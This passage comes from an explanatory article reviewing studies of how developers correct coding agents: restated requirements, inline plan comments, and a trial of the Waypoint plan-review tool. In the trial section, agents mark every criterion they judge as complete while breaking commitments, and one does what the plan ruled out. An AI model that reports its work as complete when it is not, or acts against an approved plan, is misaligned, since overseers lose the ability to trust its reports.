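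*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents with a less cooperative user. Its 72 tasks come from 42 repositories. The simulated user's way of speaking changes from one message to the next, following patterns the researchers measured in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Suppose a program exports dates one day early because it converts the timezone twice. The user may describe this exactly or say only that the export looks off, and may also suggest a cause, which may be wrong. After every turn, the researchers' software runs the tests, and the user chooses what to raise next based on the results and the agent's reply. Tasks with one problem to fix last at most five turns, and those with two linked problems at most eight. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half.

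GPT-6 Astra resolved 12.5 percent of the tasks within one turn, 70.8 percent within four and 81.9 percent within eight, the highest final figure of the eleven agents. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25 to 80.6 percent. Even the weakest agent, Kimi K3, rose from 18.1 to 56.9 percent. These agents can evidently use corrections that arrive over several turns, even when some are vague or mistaken.

However, the figures count every task resolved so far, so they can only rise. Wu and colleagues also didn't test the agents with all the information in one message, so the results don't show how much the agents lose by getting it in instalments. On the 50 tasks with a single problem, they did test the effect of a user who always described the problem clearly and named the right cause. They scored each task from 1, for a solution in the first turn, down to 0 for no solution. With the clearer user, GPT-6 Astra's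 average rose from 0.58 to 0.66 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.67 to 0.69, while Kimi K3's fell from 0.47 to 0.43.

### Does restating the requirements help?

When the current request is scattered across a chat, the natural remedy is to restate it in full. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. In RECAP, the user repeats every detail in one extra message at the end. In SNOWBALL, each message repeats everything the user has revealed so far. In a more careful version by Tack and colleagues, the software that plays the user adds an exact statement of the current request to each message after the first, leaving out any values the user has since replaced.

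| Experiment | Model | No restating | With restating | Whole task in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, repeated at the end | GPT-4o | 59.1% | 76.6% | 93.0% |
| Laban and colleagues, repeated in every message | GPT-4o | 59.1% | 65.3% | 93.0% |
| Laban and colleagues, repeated at the end | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4% | 66.5% | 86.8% |
| Laban and colleagues, repeated in every message | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4% | 61.8% | 86.8% |
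| Tack and colleagues, database queries after switches of task | GPT 5.5 | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Restating earlier instructions always helped, but it never recovered all of the lost performance. Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost. Laban and colleagues call this unrealistic because nobody in an ordinary chat knows which message will be the last. This is less of a problem in plan review, where the reviewer knows when they are about to approve.

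The remaining gap probably comes from the rest of the transcript. A restatement adds a correct version of the request but leaves the wrong guesses and outdated answers in place. Results for GPT 5.5 also suggest this, since it stayed below its single-message score even when given an exact statement of what the user currently wanted.

For conflicts between old and new code, rerunning the tests worked better than repeating the requirements. Ma and colleagues tried a recap of all earlier requirements before each new request, and a check that reran the original tests after every turn. If more tests failed than before, the model received its last working version and one more attempt. By the eighth turn, DeepSeek-V3 passed 75.8 percent of the tests without help, 80.1 percent with the recap and 87.9 percent with the check. Using both did no better than the check alone.

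The recap's small gain is partly due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 started at 91.2 percent in the recap runs and 87.6 percent in the runs without help, before the recap could have had any effect, and then fell by about 11 and 12 points respectively. The recap reduced the share of tasks that lost working behaviour from 43 to 37 percent, but the check reduced it to 12.5 percent.

A more thorough remedy is to start a new conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and take the result to a new chat. Liu and colleagues automate a similar process by having a second model rewrite the conversation as one explicit instruction, which the main model then responds to. They report that this recovers a substantial part of the lost performance.

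### What a plan document changes

Revising a plan does much of this consolidation. After each review round, the new version replaces the old one and lists in one place what the agent will do. Once the agent has deleted the step that empties the trash after 30 days, the current plan no longer mentions it. Models in these experiments did best when given only a complete, current statement. This suggests that a plan document avoids part of the problem, although these studies didn't test that.

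But the transcript of the agent that revised the plan still contains the original request, every version of the plan it wrote and every batch of comments. Even a comment that asks for a deletion quotes the unwanted text. The third comment on the bookmark plan included the words "Empty the trash automatically after 30 days", so the agent is in much the same position as a model that has just read about two bags of onions.

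So the benefit comes more from the document than from the inline comments. A developer who types corrections in a chat and has the agent rewrite the plan each time ends up with the same kind of document, provided the agent works out which passages the corrections refer to. Comments have a small advantage because the reviewer can send a dozen of them in one message. Tack and colleagues found that accuracy on maths problems fell as the number of changes over a conversation grew. Sending comments in a batch doesn't reduce the number of changes, but it gives the agent fewer chances to write an intermediate plan that is already out of date.

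A developer can get closer to the single-message condition by opening a new session and giving the agent only the approved plan. This removes the old versions and comments, but it also removes whatever the agent learned while reading the repository, so the agent may have to search for the same files again unless the plan names them. The developer also has to trust the plan more. In the experiments, the researchers prepared the complete task statement and knew it was right, whereas in plan review the agent writes it. If the agent overlooked a comment, the new session contains no record of it.

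The wording of the plan also matters. An agent may respond to a deletion by writing "do not empty the trash automatically", or by adding a section on alternatives the reviewer rejected. Both are useful to a colleague who later wonders why the trash isn't emptied automatically. But the models in Intent-Eval made more mistakes when a rejected idea appeared in an otherwise complete request, so it seems safer to keep these notes in a separate file that the agent doesn't read while it works.

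## Does pointing at the passage make a correction better?

To correct a plan precisely, a reviewer may have to specify the passage, the change they want, how much of the plan it should apply to, and the reason for it. Anchoring a comment to a passage specifies only the first of these, so the reviewer has to put the rest into words.

In the two-phase bookmark plan, "change step 2" could mean the step that keeps the database row or the one that adds a "Restore" button. Suppose the reviewer means the first and wants deleted bookmarks kept out of search. Each row of this table adds something to the correction.

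| What the reviewer writes | What the agent can still get wrong |
|---|---|
| "Change step 2", in the chat | Which of the two steps to change |
| "Change this", attached to "keep the row" | What to change it to |
| "Take the bookmark out of the search index as well", attached to the same words | Whether the restore step has to change too |
| The same, plus "and put it back when the user restores it" | Whether deleted bookmarks can appear anywhere else, such as in an export |
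| The same, plus "because deleted bookmarks should appear only in the trash" | Whether the rule has exceptions, such as a full backup |

An agent given the reason can deal with the export even though the reviewer never thought of it. It can also object that the change is unnecessary, for example if Karakeep already filters its search results somewhere else.

In a post on Cursor's forum, *Future Request and Idea on Plan Mode Improvements*, Hayrettin asked for inline edits because it isn't always easy to specify in a chat which part of a plan should change. Inline edits solve that problem, which is listed in the first row of the table.

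The value of pointing at the passage depends on how often the agent would otherwise pick the wrong one. In a hypothetical review with eight remarks, an agent that matches each remark to its passage with probability 0.95, independently of the others, places all eight correctly about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). If the probability is 0.99, it does so about 92 percent of the time. A misplaced remark can leave the original fault in place and also lead the agent to change a step that was fine.

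### Selecting a passage or describing it

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) compared selecting what to change with describing it, using an early model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Twelve people edited passages of fiction, short JavaScript functions and simple drawings. In one interface, they could select a word, a loop or a circle and type only the change, such as "synonym". In the other, a copy of ChatGPT's interface with the same model, they had to describe what they wanted to change. Each person did 12 tasks with each interface, 288 in all, and had three minutes per task.

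| Average per task | With selection | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Number of prompts | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 8% | 35% |
| Closeness to the target, as rated by the participant (1 to 5) | 4.84 | 3.89 |

With code, participants were still 27 seconds faster when they could select the part they meant, but their ratings of the result differed by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. They said code is easy to refer to in words (one wrote about "the first inner for loop"), while in a long text they had to count paragraphs and occurrences of a word. The functions were also short, at 13 and 15 lines.

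A plan is somewhere between the two. It has numbered steps and the names of files and columns, but the text within each step is ordinary prose. Selecting the passage probably helps more with a long plan that restarts its numbering than with a list of five steps.

The interface had advantages besides selection. It showed the text in a fixed position, highlighted what had changed, and had an undo button and buttons for repeating earlier prompts. The model also wrote only a replacement for the selected part, so it couldn't change anything else. With the chat interface, the model could return the whole text, and one participant called it "basically impossible" to check that the model had made only the requested change. Today's coding agents can change a few lines of a file and show a diff, so they offer some of these benefits without selection.

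Masson and colleagues also point out that some things are easier to say than to select, such as "all red circles". The same is true of plans. A reviewer who wants to rename the `deletedAt` column can say so in one sentence instead of selecting the name in three places.

### Editing the plan instead of asking for a change

A reviewer can also change the text directly, which leaves the model less to interpret. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) compared direct editing with chat in another early experiment. They built two tools that listed the model's assumptions as editable text. One worked through the analysis step by step, and the other showed all the assumptions, a plan and the code. A third tool worked like an ordinary chat.

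Eighteen people did six tasks each, and every task contained two problems the model would get wrong without help. For example, when asked for the top five products by Nivea, it would overlook the company's sub-brands and fail to clean up the ratings.

The participants felt more in control with the editable tools and found it easier to step in and to check the result. But they were no faster, and they failed so few tasks (7 of 108) that the researchers couldn't compare success rates. Failures were rare partly because whenever someone declared a task finished with a problem still in it, the researcher pointed out the problem. This happened 31 times, 13 with the chat and 10 and 8 with the two editable tools, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One participant said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas in the chat they would "just go with it".

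The editable tools regenerated everything below an edited step, so a user who corrected a late step and then an early one lost the first correction. Some participants avoided editing early steps for this reason. One wanted the tool to highlight the later parts that no longer fit instead of changing them. Similarly, an agent that rewrites the whole plan in a second review round may undo wording the reviewer fixed in the first.

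*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares editing with asking. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, displays a plan as a diagram, with a box for each step and arrows for the results passed between steps. Thirteen people from an industry research lab used it to repair faulty plans for answering questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average.

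In a basic version, the participants could edit the diagram by hand or write a request about the whole plan. They rated how well the outcome matched their intention at 6.4 out of 7 for editing and 5.6 for requests. Editing took slightly more mental effort, at 4.4 compared with 4.0. One participant likened writing a request to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would "blow up" the plan. These averages are only rough because so few people took part.

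The full version also let participants write a request about selected steps only, or have the model split or merge steps. Participants did no better with it, getting 64 percent of the questions right compared with 71 percent with the basic version. They rarely kept to one method, and often asked the model for a large change and then fixed the details by hand.

Of the 178 requests they wrote, 169 specified what to do, such as splitting a step, and the other nine only described what was wrong. Specifying the change suits a reviewer who knows how to fix the problem. A reviewer who writes only "deleted bookmarks still turn up in search" leaves the agent to decide whether to remove them from the index or filter the results.

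### Showing the agent where to look without confining it

AMBIPOM's second experiment tested how much of a plan the model should see and be allowed to change. He et al. broke 200 correct plans in different ways, such as by removing a step, to produce 1,150 faulty ones. They then gave a model an instruction that would reverse the damage.

In the first condition, the model saw the whole plan and could change any of it, with an instruction that named the steps by their identifiers. In the second, it saw only the selected steps and had to keep their connections to the rest of the plan unchanged. In the third, it saw the whole plan but could still rewrite only the selected steps. For the maths problems, the researchers ran the repaired plans and checked the answers.

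| Repair | Whole plan, steps named | Selected steps only | Selected steps, whole plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Correct the description of a step | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

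Restricting the model did no harm when it only had to correct a description. The restriction did severe harm when the model had to add a step or merge parallel ones, which can affect how several steps connect. Letting the model see the rest of the plan solved only part of the problem.

He and colleagues describe this as a comparison of global and targeted feedback, but the result is better evidence against confining an agent to the passage than against pointing at it with an inline comment. The global instructions named the exact steps, so they identified the place at least as precisely as an anchor would. The targeted instructions deliberately left the identifiers out and relied on the selection.

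An inline comment in a tool like Plannotator is closest to the first condition, because it quotes the passage but leaves the agent free to change the rest of the plan. In the experiment, the unrestricted model left 97 to 100 percent of the other steps unchanged, depending on the repair, while the restricted models had to leave them all unchanged.

DirectGPT also confined its model to the selection and did well, but most of its tasks were local. Replacing a word in a story with a synonym rarely requires a change three paragraphs later. The result may not apply to a cross-cutting comment, such as the one about the search index, which requires changes outside the selection.

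### What people know that the agent doesn't

A reviewer's comments matter most when they contain something the agent couldn't have worked out. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and work with files. Users can edit the steps of its plan or type a request for changes, and the agent starts only after they accept the plan.

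The researchers suggest four ways planning together could help. A plan can expose an ambiguous request before the agent spends hours on the wrong task. Users can add what they already know. In some fields, they may be better planners than the agent. A person who has seen the plan may not have to watch the work as closely.

The second of these explains why an agent can't ask about everything it needs. In the researchers' example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. The request isn't ambiguous, so the agent has no reason to ask, and the user finds out about the problem only by reading the plan.

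Mozannar and colleagues call these benefits hypotheses. They evaluated the prototype on standard agent tests, with simulated users, in qualitative studies with real users, and in safety tests. These evaluations cover much more than the plan editor, so they are of limited use for deciding how people should correct a plan.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a similar system for scientists in which the plan is part of a shared document. The scientist and the agent can alternate between planning and carrying out steps, and either can do a given step. A reviewer who is unsure about a late step can therefore see how an earlier one turns out before correcting the later one.

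*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects real coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish them, and these records show what people write when they correct an agent. The first release came out in April, and by September the collection had almost 18,000 sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts and interrupted the agent in about 4.5 percent of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

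The researchers divide pushback into three kinds, which give the agent very different amounts to work with:

- In a correction, the user supplies missing information or a new direction, for example that an API uses POST and not GET.
- In a rejection, such as "undo that", the user makes it clear that the work is unwanted but doesn't ask for anything in its place.
- In a failure report, such as "it's still crashing", the user describes a symptom, and the agent has to find both the place and the change.

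An anchor could help with some of these. In one session with a very low rating, the agent kept adjusting the wrong animation setting even after the user corrected it, and a comment on the right line might have ended the confusion. In another, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The agent had ignored a clear instruction, so pointing at the file more precisely might not have helped.

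The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps making detailed corrections to how the agent pursues it. This is encouraging for inline comments, which suit detailed corrections.

Users also seem to step in when they see a plan. Attempts to leave plan mode made up 14.7 percent of the agent's last actions in turns that users interrupted, but only 0.1 percent of all its actions. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that users often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code. The logs may record some rejected plans as interruptions, but that would still mean that people were reading plans and turning them down.

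The 46 percent is a rough figure. A small language model assigned the labels. In a test on 100 prompts, it agreed with people 79 percent of the time on whether a prompt was pushback and 67 percent of the time on which kind, if any. The developers were also early users of a new logging tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions came from its maker's repository.

### Does it help to include the exact change?

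A reviewer commenting on a specific line can describe the problem or write out the replacement. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied this with the roles reversed, using 54,713 review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex wrote on people's code. Developers resolved 75.5 percent of the comments that included an inline code suggestion, a replacement they could apply directly on GitHub, and 64.5 percent of those without one.

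These comments were already attached to code, so the 11-point difference concerns the second of the four things, the change itself, rather than the place. The study shows only a correlation, so it doesn't establish that writing out the change makes people more likely to act on a comment.

The agents decided when to include a suggestion, and they probably did so more often when the fix was short and obvious. They included one in about two-thirds of their comments on matters such as naming, structure and documentation, but in about two-fifths of those on functional faults. Developers also resolved more comments of the first kind, with or without a suggestion. Within each group, they still resolved more of the comments that included a suggestion, by 9 percentage points in the first group and 13 for functional faults, so the type of comment doesn't explain the whole difference. But difficulty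 also varies within each group, since a misspelt name is easier to fix than an inconsistent naming scheme.

When the researchers also controlled for length, clarity and several other features of the comments, the odds of resolution were still about 62 percent higher with a suggestion. But all these features together predicted very little. Given one comment that developers acted on and one that they didn't, the statistical model would rank them correctly only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Copilot wrote more than four-fifths of the comments, and the pattern comes largely from those.

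Resolution is also an imperfect measure of success, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. An experiment that randomly removed the suggestions from half the comments would give a much better answer.

The study's finding about explanations has a similar problem. Developers resolved 84 percent of the comments that gave no explanation, a higher rate than for comments that gave one. But only 653 comments had no explanation, and most of those concerned documentation, layout or names, where hardly anyone needs a reason. The finding doesn't suggest that reviewers should leave out the reason when they ask an agent to change how deletion works.

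### When the whole approach is wrong

A reviewer can improve every sentence of a plan and still approve a bad plan. The bookmark plan keeps deleted bookmarks in the same table as the others and marks them with a date, so every part of the program that reads the table may have to leave them out. A careful reviewer might notice the problem in search, then in the list views, then in the export, and write a good comment on each. The agent makes all three changes, but six months later someone adds a feature that reads the table and forgets to leave out the deleted bookmarks, so they turn up again.

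The plan might have been better if it had enforced the rule in one shared function or moved deleted bookmarks to their own table, but no single sentence in it is obviously wrong. The closest is the first step, which adds the column and looks harmless. If a tool invites comments on particular passages, a reviewer may look for faults within those passages and miss a fault in the plan as a whole.

The tools do let reviewers respond to the plan as a whole. Plannotator accepts global comments, AgentClick lets the reviewer ask for a complete rewrite, and a reviewer can always reject a plan. People can use these options when they know they need them. Everyone in the DirectGPT study managed the tasks that affected a whole text, such as putting it into the future tense, without selecting anything. AMBIPOM's users tended to write requests about the whole plan when they expected to change a lot of it,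 and in the benchmark such requests were also the best way to add missing steps.

But the instructions in the DirectGPT study told participants what to change, whereas a plan's reviewer has to realise that the approach is wrong, and a box for global comments doesn't help with that. Like the AMBIPOM participant who avoided replanning whole diagrams, some reviewers may also hesitate to ask for a new approach because they don't want to lose a plan they have spent time correcting. Saved versions should reduce this worry, because the reviewer can go back to the old plan if the new one is worse.

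It therefore makes sense to settle the approach in the first review round and leave the details for the second. If a reviewer asks for a separate table and, in the same batch, sends eleven remarks about the old steps, the agent has to work out which remarks still apply.

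## What happened when developers reviewed plans with and without inline comments?

Felder and colleagues tested inline comments on plans for changing a real codebase, whereas the experiments on selecting and editing passages used stories, short functions, data analyses and plans for answering general questions. In November 2026 they published Waypoint, a review tool they built after interviewing developers, along with a trial of it. Each of the 16 people in the trial planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans, so the researchers could check whether the code included what the reviewers had asked for.

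### Five problems with ordinary plans

Felder and colleagues found their ten interviewees through their professional networks. Nine worked at large software companies and one was a student, and their experience ranged from internships to more than ten years. The researchers identified five problems from the interviews.

Six of the ten developers read plans superficially, skimming them, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but later read every line of the code. Another read a page at most, and later estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them half an hour during deployment. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter,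 Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Plans also depended on facts that didn't appear in them. One plan relied on a connection that a network restriction made impossible, but the restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another developer mentioned constraints that existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer who doesn't already know the missing fact can't find this kind of fault by reading the plan, however carefully.

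Confusing step numbers were not the only thing that made giving feedback awkward. One developer had to navigate hundreds of lines in a terminal. Another let the agent try a revision once, then edited the plan by hand. This developer found that changes affecting several parts of a plan were especially likely to fail.

The other two problems arose after approval. An accepted plan didn't guarantee the result, and one developer had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out of the code. The reasons behind a change could also be lost when the session ended. This matters more if people rely on the plan instead of the code. One interviewee barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it" in the plan.

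### A plan format designed for review

Waypoint is a VS Code extension that works with an unmodified coding agent. Its instruction files cover how the agent should research the repository, write the plan, revise it after a review round, and carry it out. The plan is a Markdown file in the repository, so it remains after the session ends.

It opens with the expected result, a list of what the plan excludes, and an account of which code, documents and outside systems the agent inspected and which it couldn't reach. A reviewer who knows about the other team's wiki can at least see that the agent never opened it. The phases that follow contain labelled assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria. For Karakeep's recoverable delete, part of a phase might look like this (the content is invented and the layout simplified):

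```
ASSUMPTION A1 (evidence: seen in the repository)
  All list views load their bookmarks through one function.
  Source: [link to the file and function]

ASSUMPTION A2 (no evidence yet; criterion C2 will test it)
  The search index can filter on a deletion date.

Decision D1 is to keep deleted bookmarks in the same table, marked with a date, so that a restored bookmark keeps its lists and tags. The rejected alternative was a separate table for deleted bookmarks.

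ACCEPTANCE CRITERIA
  C1  A restored bookmark has the same tags as before.  [test]
  C2  A search returns no deleted bookmarks.            [test]
  C3  The Trash page is easy to understand.             [person]
```

For each assumption, the agent must state whether it saw evidence in the repository, relied on a named outside source, plans to test the assumption later, or is merely asserting it. If the evidence isn't from the repository, the agent must either link the assumption to a criterion that will test it or explain what follows if the assumption is false. For each decision, the agent gives its reason and the alternatives it rejected. It can also flag a decision that departs from the request or the existing code, or that affects something sensitive, such as a security boundary.

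An acceptance criterion is a yes-or-no condition that the finished work must meet. If the agent can check the condition, the plan includes the command or test and the expected result. Only a person can mark the remaining criteria as met.

This format helps reviewers catch decisions that they can miss even when they comment well on single sentences. In the two-phase bookmark plan, the choice to keep deleted bookmarks in the same table was hidden in a harmless-looking step about a new column. This format lists that choice as a decision next to the alternative, so a reviewer who would have preferred a separate table can see it and object. However, the agent that carries out the plan also reads the rejected alternatives and may act on them, as the models in Intent-Eval sometimes did with ideas that the user had turned down.

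Waypoint also puts lists of edits, commands and other material meant for the agent into blocks that start out collapsed. After drafting the plan, the agent rereads it twice, first to find assumptions it used without stating them, and then to move material meant for the agent out of the reviewer's way. This saves a lot of reading, but the agent decides what deserves the reviewer's attention. An agent that has misunderstood the request might collapse the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

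The reviewer can comment on any passage, mark a comment as cross-cutting, edit the text, reject an assumption or decision, and add or remove acceptance criteria. Waypoint treats anything the reviewer doesn't reject as accepted, because requiring a series of confirmations could encourage the same habit of pressing Enter without thinking. When the reviewer sends the comments, Waypoint saves the plan, the comments and the resulting request together as a read-only version. Assumptions, decisions and criteria keep their identifiers in the next version.

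Accepting the plan seals it and starts the implementation. The agent then has to run the checks, attach its evidence to each criterion, and give a reason if it overrides a failed check.

### How the trial worked

The 16 participants included nine developers from junior to senior level, a tech lead, four students and two researchers. All had professional experience in software engineering and used AI coding assistants at least weekly, but half used plan mode rarely, sometimes or never. None knew Karakeep's code.

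Everyone planned two features. One was the recoverable delete. The other let people arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand and pin some to the top, and it kept that order after a reload and on other devices. Both required changes to the database, the server and the interface. The researchers chose requests that nobody had yet resolved, so the agents were less likely to reproduce a known solution.

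Each participant used Waypoint for one feature and the agent's native plan mode for the other. Eight worked with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 5, and eight with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers varied the order of the tools and the features so that practice wouldn't consistently favour one tool.

Participants could consult the repository and the running application while they reviewed. They stopped when they judged the plan good enough for an agent to carry out alone, and they never saw any code written from it. After each session, they filled in a questionnaire and answered three quiz questions from memory.

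### What the reviewers asked for

Participants sent feedback in 21 review rounds with each tool, but they gave more feedback per round with Waypoint. With Waypoint, they made 56 comments, eight changes to acceptance criteria, two direct edits and one cross-cutting request. With the native plan modes, they wrote 29 prompts and rejected three plans. Because a single prompt can contain several requests, Felder and colleagues split all the feedback into separate requests, questions and endorsements, which they call interventions. They counted 83 interventions with Waypoint and 54 with the native plan modes.

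| Purpose of the intervention | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct or add to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Specify how to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Ask a question about the plan | 17 | 11 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change how the plan is presented | 7 | 12 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorse part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
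| Total | 83 | 54 |

With Waypoint, participants paid more attention to the software's behaviour and how to test it, and less to making the plan readable. They made only two direct edits, surprisingly few for a tool that makes editing easy, though in unfamiliar code it makes sense to point out a problem and let the agent work out the new wording. Participants intervened selectively with both tools, and seven of the 32 sessions contained no coded intervention.

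Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the native plan modes, including the time the agents spent on revisions. Fourteen of the 16 participants took longer with Waypoint. The extra time could explain much of the increase in useful feedback, because the rate of such feedback rose only slightly. Participants corrected behaviour or asked for tests about once every 8 minutes with Waypoint (35 times in 288 minutes) and once every 10 minutes without it (13 times in about 131 minutes).

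The agents addressed almost all the feedback that developers typed in native plan mode. In those sessions, the accepted plans reflected 38 interventions, six more led to an explanation without a change, and two had no effect. With Waypoint, the accepted plans reflected 73 interventions, and another eight led to explanations. Developers gave less feedback in native plan mode, and they may have kept quiet about problems that were tedious to describe.

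The developers' ratings suggest this too. Among the questionnaire items selected here, ratings with and without inline comments differed most on how easy it was to give feedback on a specific part of the plan.

| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| It was easy to give feedback on specific parts | 4.71 | 2.86 |
| I was in control | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| I could judge the plan's assumptions | 3.81 | 3.13 |
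| I am confident about the next steps | 4.31 | 3.63 |
| I trust the planning tool | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| I would let the agent carry out this plan without further changes | 3.88 | 3.38 |

Most of these statements are paraphrased, and all six differences are statistically significant. Participants also considered the Waypoint plans more complete, but not significantly more correct. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly, even though reviewing took more than twice as long.

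### From the approved plan to the code

In the second part of the study, agents carried out all 32 accepted plans in fresh copies of the repository, with no person involved. In another 16 runs, agents implemented the features without a plan. All 48 implementations passed every test that Felder and colleagues had written for the two features.

The tests were too narrow to show whether this result means that plans make no difference to features of this size. They covered the database and the server, but not the interface or the background processes that handle search. One native implementation passed every test even though its code failed type checking (an automatic check that the parts of a program fit together) and the agent had stopped after the server work, without making the planned web and mobile changes.

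The researchers also traced the reviewers' own requests. They counted a request as a commitment if it concerned the software's behaviour, construction or testing, was in the accepted plan, and could be checked in the result. Thirteen of the participants made 51 such requests. The agents kept 31 of 33 commitments (94 percent) in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 (61 percent) in the native plans.

One of the commitments they kept came from a participant using native plan mode, who wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the search indexes but not appear in the results. The agent stored the deletion date in the indexes and filtered on it, so when a user restored a bookmark, its old index entry became searchable again. This avoids the fault in the invented bookmark plan, where restored bookmarks never returned to search.

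Another native participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code individually. The plan began with a shared module that the program would use to read its bookmarks. The agent built the module, used it in one place, and added separate filters for deleted bookmarks across 34 files. The result passed the tests, but any new code that reads the bookmarks table will need its own filter.

Of the seven broken native commitments, only that one concerned the software itself. The other six concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small steps. For instance, one participant had the feature request copied into the plan so that the agent could check its finished work against every requirement, but the agent never made that check.

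Both of the broken Waypoint commitments concerned the software. In one case, the agent built the server's part of a restore function but not the interface the reviewer had asked for. In the other, the reviewer wanted the server to determine the order of a list. The plan explicitly ruled out setting the order in the browser after the page had loaded, but the agent did so anyway. This resembles the mistakes with rejected ideas in Intent-Eval, although one case isn't enough to show that mentioning the excluded method caused the error.

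Waypoint's better record on commitments therefore comes from testing and working procedure, which its instructions to the implementing agent specifically cover. This fits the other measures, where the clearest difference is in the number of tests the agents wrote.

| Outcome of the implementations | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent added tests | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
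| Average number of test cases added | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Runs that broke an existing test | 0 | 2 |
| Runs that passed type checking | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Average time | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Average cost | $4.15 | $3.29 |

Implementation with Waypoint took about 45 percent longer and cost about 26 percent more, but developers get more tests and a record of what the agent checked. The 16 plans contained 210 acceptance criteria. The agents were allowed to judge 161 of these, and they marked all 161 complete, with evidence attached. The other 49 required a person, and nobody evaluated them. The record is the agent's own account of its work, and the agents broke two commitments in the same 16 runs where they marked all their criteria complete.

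### How much of the difference comes from the comments?

The trial compared two complete ways of working. With Waypoint, the agent wrote a different kind of plan, the reviewer read it in a different interface, and the implementing agent followed different instructions. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore can't be credited to any one feature.

The ease of giving specific feedback is the result most clearly connected to comments, because participants described this advantage themselves. One said they no longer had to "copy paste the part" into the chat. The fall in requests about presentation probably has more to do with the plan format. The rise in requests for tests could come from either, since a visible list of acceptance criteria reminds people to think about testing, and comments make it easy to ask for more tests. Comments probably contributed little to the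 better record on commitments, because by that stage the requests were already in the plan.

A version of Waypoint with the same plans but only a chat box for feedback, or one with ordinary plans and inline comments, would have helped to separate these explanations.

The trial also didn't compare Waypoint with the best existing alternative. The records of the native sessions contain only typed prompts and rejections, and the study reports no edits made in a text editor, although Claude Code's terminal also allows them. Ultraplan, the preview described in Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026), already offered inline comments on plans before the trial's version of Claude Code came out. The trial therefore doesn't show that Waypoint is better than other tools with inline comments, such as Anthropic's VS Code extension.

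After using both tools, 15 of the 16 participants chose Waypoint as making feedback easier, and 14 chose it as making them more confident about large or risky changes. These opinions also need some caution, because people may favor a tool they think is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that worked identically but were labeled "old" and "new". Up to 77 percent preferred the "new" one. The effect on ratings was smaller, at most 7.1 percent for the search engines.

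Loyalty to the researcher can have a similar effect. *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) found in 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. Waypoint's designers ran their own trial, and participants may have guessed whose tool it was. Participants also watched a tutorial on Waypoint's features before using it, and some may have written comments because the tutorial had just shown them how.

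These biases are unlikely to account for the whole gap on specific feedback (4.71 versus 2.86, a 65 percent increase). They are a more serious concern for half-point differences, such as the one in willingness to let the agent proceed. That difference (p = .035) could also be due to chance, because it is close to the usual significance threshold and the researchers tested more than twenty questionnaire items separately.

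The sample also limits the results. Fourteen of the 16 participants had at most five years' experience, and all were reviewing plans for a program they had just seen. Reviewers at Microsoft who already knew the files found subtler problems. Experienced developers working on their own code might benefit less from Waypoint's explanations, or more from the chance to correct them. Both features also came from the same web application and had to be small enough to review in one session.

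### More willing to approve, but no better at the quiz

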